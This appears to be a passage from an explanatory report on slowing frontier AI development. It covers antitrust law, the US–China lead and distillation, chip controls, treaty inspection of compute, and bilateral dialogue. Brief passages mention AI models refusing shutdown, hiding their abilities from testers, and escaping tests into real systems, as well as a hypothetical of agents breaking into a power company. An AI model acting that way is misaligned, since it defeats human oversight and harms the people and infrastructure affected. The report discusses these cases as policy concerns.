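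| Amodei's essay, September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No announced joint limits on progress |
| White House accord, September | Four layers of control at six companies | Deadlines for putting them in place |

### Is it legal to slow down together?

Competition law exists largely to stop companies from making agreements that leave their customers worse off. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation.

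The Supreme Court rejected a related defence in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that competitors could not justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The 2018 warning about AI closely resembles the engineers' argument. It may be a sound argument for a new law, but companies would be taking a risk if they relied on it in court.

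Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs claim that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but object to private agreements between companies with an interest in the result. In November a judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or broke the law.

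Competition lawyers disagree about how strong such claims are. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He thinks the law protects such agreements as restrictions that support a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have weakened their position by talking about slowing down. Clubic reports that he thinks they could have stressed joint work on safety methods and treated later releases as a consequence of that work.

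An agreement about safety can also make products worse. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, while working together on technology for cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could likewise turn a minimum safety standard into a maximum. An agreement would be easier to defend if it left every company free to take more care than the others.

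In December 2024 the US government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and it had not replaced them by July 2026, leaving American companies with little official guidance, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. An article in Lawfare proposes that Congress create safe harbours for safety work, and that regulators promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of condemning it automatically.

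Without an antitrust exemption, each company can still admit evaluators, publish its tests or delay a model on its own, and companies can jointly ask a government to regulate them. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. But these steps do not include a promise to slow down if rivals do, which is what companies in an assurance game need most. A later Lawfare article raises the same problem with a coordinated pause, which may be both the industry's most valuable safety measure and the one most at legal risk under competition law.

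A government could remove much of the problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a law are not making a private agreement. They would also find it harder to use safety talks as a cover for discussing prices or customers. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

### Do the rules protect the largest companies?

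Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety to lobby for a regulatory "moat" against competitors. David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called the exemption request a pretext for building a cartel. Some history supports their concern. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own supporters, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court later let a plastic conduit maker keep the damages it had won.

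Even fair rules can favour big companies. Annual evaluations costing $10 million would take 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10 per cent of the revenue of one with $100 million. Lawmakers can spare smaller companies, as California does by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Another article in Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for reducing the burden on companies that are not at the frontier. But a small company can sometimes build a dangerous model, especially by copying a larger one, so a threshold based on a model's capabilities would miss fewer dangerous models than one based on revenue.

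A speed limit on AI progress can protect the leader, depending on its form. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some scale and its nearest rival scores 80. If nobody may go above 110 this year, the rival can catch up completely. If each company may improve by at most 10 per cent, the leader reaches 110 and the rival only 88, so the gap grows from 20 points to 22. A leader negotiating with its competitors would therefore have a reason to prefer the percentage limit.

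## Slowing down while a rival state does not

Limits on how fast American companies develop AI would not bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Critics of such limits therefore object that China would carry on and take the lead. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts".

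The objection's strength depends on the size of the American lead, how much of that lead a slowdown would use up, and how much of China's progress depends on American work. If Chinese developers advance partly by following American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too, whatever their government wanted.

### How large the lead is

The usual way to measure how far China is behind is to take the best Chinese model and see how long ago an American model first did equally well. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model, which can only be forecast. It will be longer than the backward-looking gap if American progress has been speeding up and Chinese progress does not speed up.

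The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many test scores into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 on the index in December 2025, below the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had reached in April. But both scores have a margin of error of two to four points, so comparing these two models alone cannot show how far behind China was.

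Other estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts three to six months. Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Fable. Chris McGuire said in a discussion published by the think tank CFR that a joint assessment by the American and British governments put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. These figures agree partly because they draw on the same kinds of public tests.

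The gap is probably shorter for some skills. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 impressed Silicon Valley in June 2026 by matching models such as Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with software tools. However, Epoch AI dates each model by its public release, and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The American lead may therefore be longer than the gap between public releases.

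### How much China gains by following

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers. On these figures, *fast following*, which means catching up cheaply by learning from, copying or training on the leader's work, shortens China's lag by about half a year.

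ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding close behind another to save energy. Distillation, or training a model on another model's output, is one way of following a leading developer. A developer that waits a few months can also buy training data at a fraction of its original price, imitate methods that American companies have already shown to work, or steal secrets.

IFP, the Washington think tank, calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with more computing in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates, from evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that China recovers 6.5 months of that lead through unauthorised distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that China gains somewhat more in total from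 following, because of the other methods. It also thinks unreleased American models add about two months to the lead, which its headline figures leave out.

The calculated gap is less reliable than the observed one, because nobody has watched Chinese developers work without American models to learn from, and the evidence on distillation is thin. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls its benefits "very jagged". Distillation can help enormously with a skill that a developer has no system for training, but most of it is routine work on data, so a single figure in months does not show how much its effect varies.

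Chinese developers may also do more with less computing. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and the best Chinese ideas spread to America too. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade his AI division to distil other companies' models, partly because he thought distilling could help it catch up but would make it hard to overtake them. If he is right, a Chinese developer that kept copying would struggle to pass an American one that had slowed down. But his order also shows that a large Chinese company is preparing to do without American models.

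### Limiting computing or research methods

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the United States limits what companies put into development, such as how much computing power they use or how far they let AI automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

This is because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing as the last. An advantage of 16 times amounts to four doublings, so if each doubling counts equally, each is worth about three and a quarter months of lead. The table shows what would happen if American developers gave up some of their computing. Of the last two columns, one assumes that China always recovers half the lead by following, and the other assumes that it always recovers 6.5 months.

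| Computing given up | Remaining advantage | Lead without following | Lead if China recovers half | Lead if China recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

Giving up half therefore still leaves a lead under either assumption, but giving up three quarters may not. We cannot tell from present evidence which assumption is closer to the truth.

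Most safety rules would have a far smaller effect than this. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the cost of concrete safety demands at "maybe 1-2%". By the same arithmetic, losing 2 per cent of American computing would shorten the lead by about three days.

A complete halt would shrink the American lead the most. If these estimates are right and computing power determines the pace of progress, China could draw level after about six and a half months by copying models already on sale. With no better models left to copy, it would start to pass the American ones only about 13 months into the halt. So even a one-year halt would not obviously put China ahead, although it would use up nearly all of the American lead.

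The effect of limiting automated research is the hardest to estimate, because the calculation assumes that the next two years will resemble the last few. If AI is about to make research much faster, a country that forgoes automated research could lose more ground in six months than the past relation between computing and progress suggests.

### Holding finished models back

The second kind of slowdown lets companies keep building but makes them test each model longer before release. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

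Suppose a Chinese developer can match an American model either by following it, which takes 6.5 months from its release, or by working alone, which takes 13 months from when the Americans finish it. The developer catches up on whichever date comes first.

| Delay before release | China matches the model, counted from its completion | Counted from its release |
|---|---|---|
| None | After 6.5 months | After 6.5 months |
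| 6 months | After 12.5 months | After 6.5 months |
| 12 months | After 13 months | After 1 month |

A six-month delay does not shorten the American company's lead in the market and nearly doubles its lead in the laboratory. A 12-month delay adds almost nothing more to the laboratory lead, and a Chinese equivalent appears only a month after the American release. The example exaggerates the benefit of waiting, because spies, research papers and departing staff can carry ideas to China before a release. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese rivals.

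Holding models back isn't pacing, as ChinaTalk points out, because AI capabilities continue to grow inside the companies.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences against distillation have cut the data that others harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers used to recover a model's hidden reasoning 54 per cent of the time and now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. If such defences stop China from distilling American models, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, and American companies could accept stricter limits on computing. Holding models back would achieve less, because China would already have lost the help it got from them. But a customer can still see the code that a model writes and the tools it uses, and Chinese developers can test that code and train on whatever works. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences.

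### How much lead would be enough?

Even a correct estimate of the lead may not persuade anyone to slow down. Dario Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". When Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that the demand for a bigger lead could become a permanent argument against regulation.

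Qian finds that people who cannot show that Chinese models are ahead often point to another Chinese advantage, such as talent or electricity. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China does generate about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and extra power does not replace them. She thinks fear of losing makes people mistake selective evidence for proof.

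This is the most serious difficulty for ChinaTalk's conclusion, although Qian was not replying to it. People can see a seven-month lead as room to slow down or as a reason to hurry, depending on what they already fear. Congress could reduce the problem by setting the terms beforehand, for instance by requiring longer tests while a named index shows a lead of at least four months. Officials would then have to justify any change to that threshold.

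The objection also overlooks that China has slowed down for reasons of its own. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. The government's main concern was political content, so the delay is not evidence that it would do the same over loss of control. But the government has shown that it can delay its whole industry even while American companies are racing ahead.

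### Buying time with chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, partly to keep a lead that could give it time to work on safety. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make computing about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. If the controls halved China's computing while American companies halved their own, the American companies would keep their 16-fold advantage, so controls can allow them to slow down without losing ground.

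Anthropic argues for stricter controls in *2028*, a paper on two possible futures. It says that closing loopholes and stopping distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, but its reasoning is close to IFP's estimate of the lead without distillation.

The largest loophole in US chip controls was abroad. According to McGuire, the White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. A rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain data centres outside China that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next flagship model, expected in November, could slip into 2027. Lin also cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said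 that losing all foreign computing could stretch the time between the company's major releases from six months to more than a year. Analysts told Lin that Huawei's chips might partly fill the gap by 2027, so the delay from the controls may be short.

Controls can also make the race more intense. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within days of the new rule. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China had suspended a ban on exporting certain critical minerals to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later in November, and the two countries' wider trade truce was due to expire in January. A state that loses access to foreign chips has more reason to build its own industry and less reason to trust a proposal for joint restraint. If an American recommends both pacing and tighter controls, Chinese officials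 may suspect that the aim is to slow only China.

Export controls make the race safer if American companies use their longer lead to test more, but if the companies carry on at full speed, the controls add to the hostility without improving safety. Washington could also offer to relax controls in return for verified limits on both sides. Trump has instead suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

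### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement that bound both countries would answer the objection. According to Astral Codex Ten, the campaign group Pause AI wants an international pause on AI development, enforced by a treaty that China would sign. Each country would then need to know that the other was complying.

Chips are easier to monitor than algorithms, because an algorithm fits on a memory stick while large-scale training takes tens of thousands of specialised processors. Each country could declare its advanced chips by serial number, and inspectors could compare the lists with the records of the few factories that make them. China's own factories would have to admit inspectors too.

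A few hidden chips would not matter much. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that training Musk's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, so 10,000 hidden chips would need about four years to do the same training, and 100,000 would need about five months. Running 10,000 chips would take no more power than a large factory uses, but 100,000 would draw some 140 megawatts with cooling, as much as a small city, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity records.

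The limits would have to tighten over time. If developers learned each year to train the same model with a third of the computing needed the year before, training it on those 10,000 chips would take 16 months after one year of progress and about five months after two.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the declared chips were doing. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while small, separate groups of chips are enough to answer customers' questions. An agreement could therefore limit the connections between groups. Alternatively, operators could keep records of each training run, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts to confirm that the records were true. The inspectors would probably have to do this in a sealed room, on computers that both sides had examined, so that they could not take a model away.

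Engineers could build some of the checking into the chips. For example, if a chip answers a coded signal within ten milliseconds, it cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the sender, because nothing travels faster than light. But the Chinese government already worries about hidden access in foreign chips, so it would hardly trust an American device that reported on its data centres. Both countries would need to take the device apart before they could trust it.

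The Cold War offers a precedent for inspection that protects secrets. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Neither group needed to see how the other side designed its missiles. AI inspectors would have a harder job because they would need to look at the work itself. Someone would also first have to test the inspection methods on a working data centre.

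### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

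Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If American AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take the accident for an attack unless Washington warned it quickly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Apart from the leaders' meeting, there is little public sign of what the dialogue has done.

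Neither government has agreed to slow down. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that "we have to be careful".

Chinese state media treated the September appeals by American company heads as a trick. China Daily called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called Anthropic's a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei openly wants to combine pacing with the largest possible lead over China, but that does not mean he invented the danger to gain that lead. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China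 Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

China's official documents support her reading. On 14 September, the national standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its speed and direction may exceed human control. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test and into real systems. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control, but none includes slowing development, and the committee calls innovation the first priority. It also lists export controls by "individual countries" among the risks to AI safety. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a Chinese law professor explains that the framework is guidance and not law, although regulators may use it as a yardstick.

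### Cooperating at full speed

*The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, proposes a way for the two countries to cooperate on safety without slowing down. Zhang and Du argue that the United States could benefit without trusting China, sharing its best models or delaying its own work. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and third countries.

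This kind of cooperation is much easier to agree on than a limit on computing, and neither side would have to give up any lead it has. But companies would still be under the same pressure to cut tests short, and an incident report would arrive only after something had gone wrong. Such cooperation is better suited to escaped agents and stolen tools than to a system that nobody can correct.

Even the modest version requires each side to admit its accidents. Zhang and Du acknowledge that reporting a failure hurts whoever reports it and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. Schaefer's podcast raises the possibility that China would respond to a major incident as it did to COVID-19, by closing itself off instead of sharing what had happened. American officials might also hesitate to tell Beijing about a flaw in a model that their own armed forces use. A fixed deadline for reports, like the 72 hours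 that New York's RAISE Act allows developers, would at least show when either side had broken its promise.
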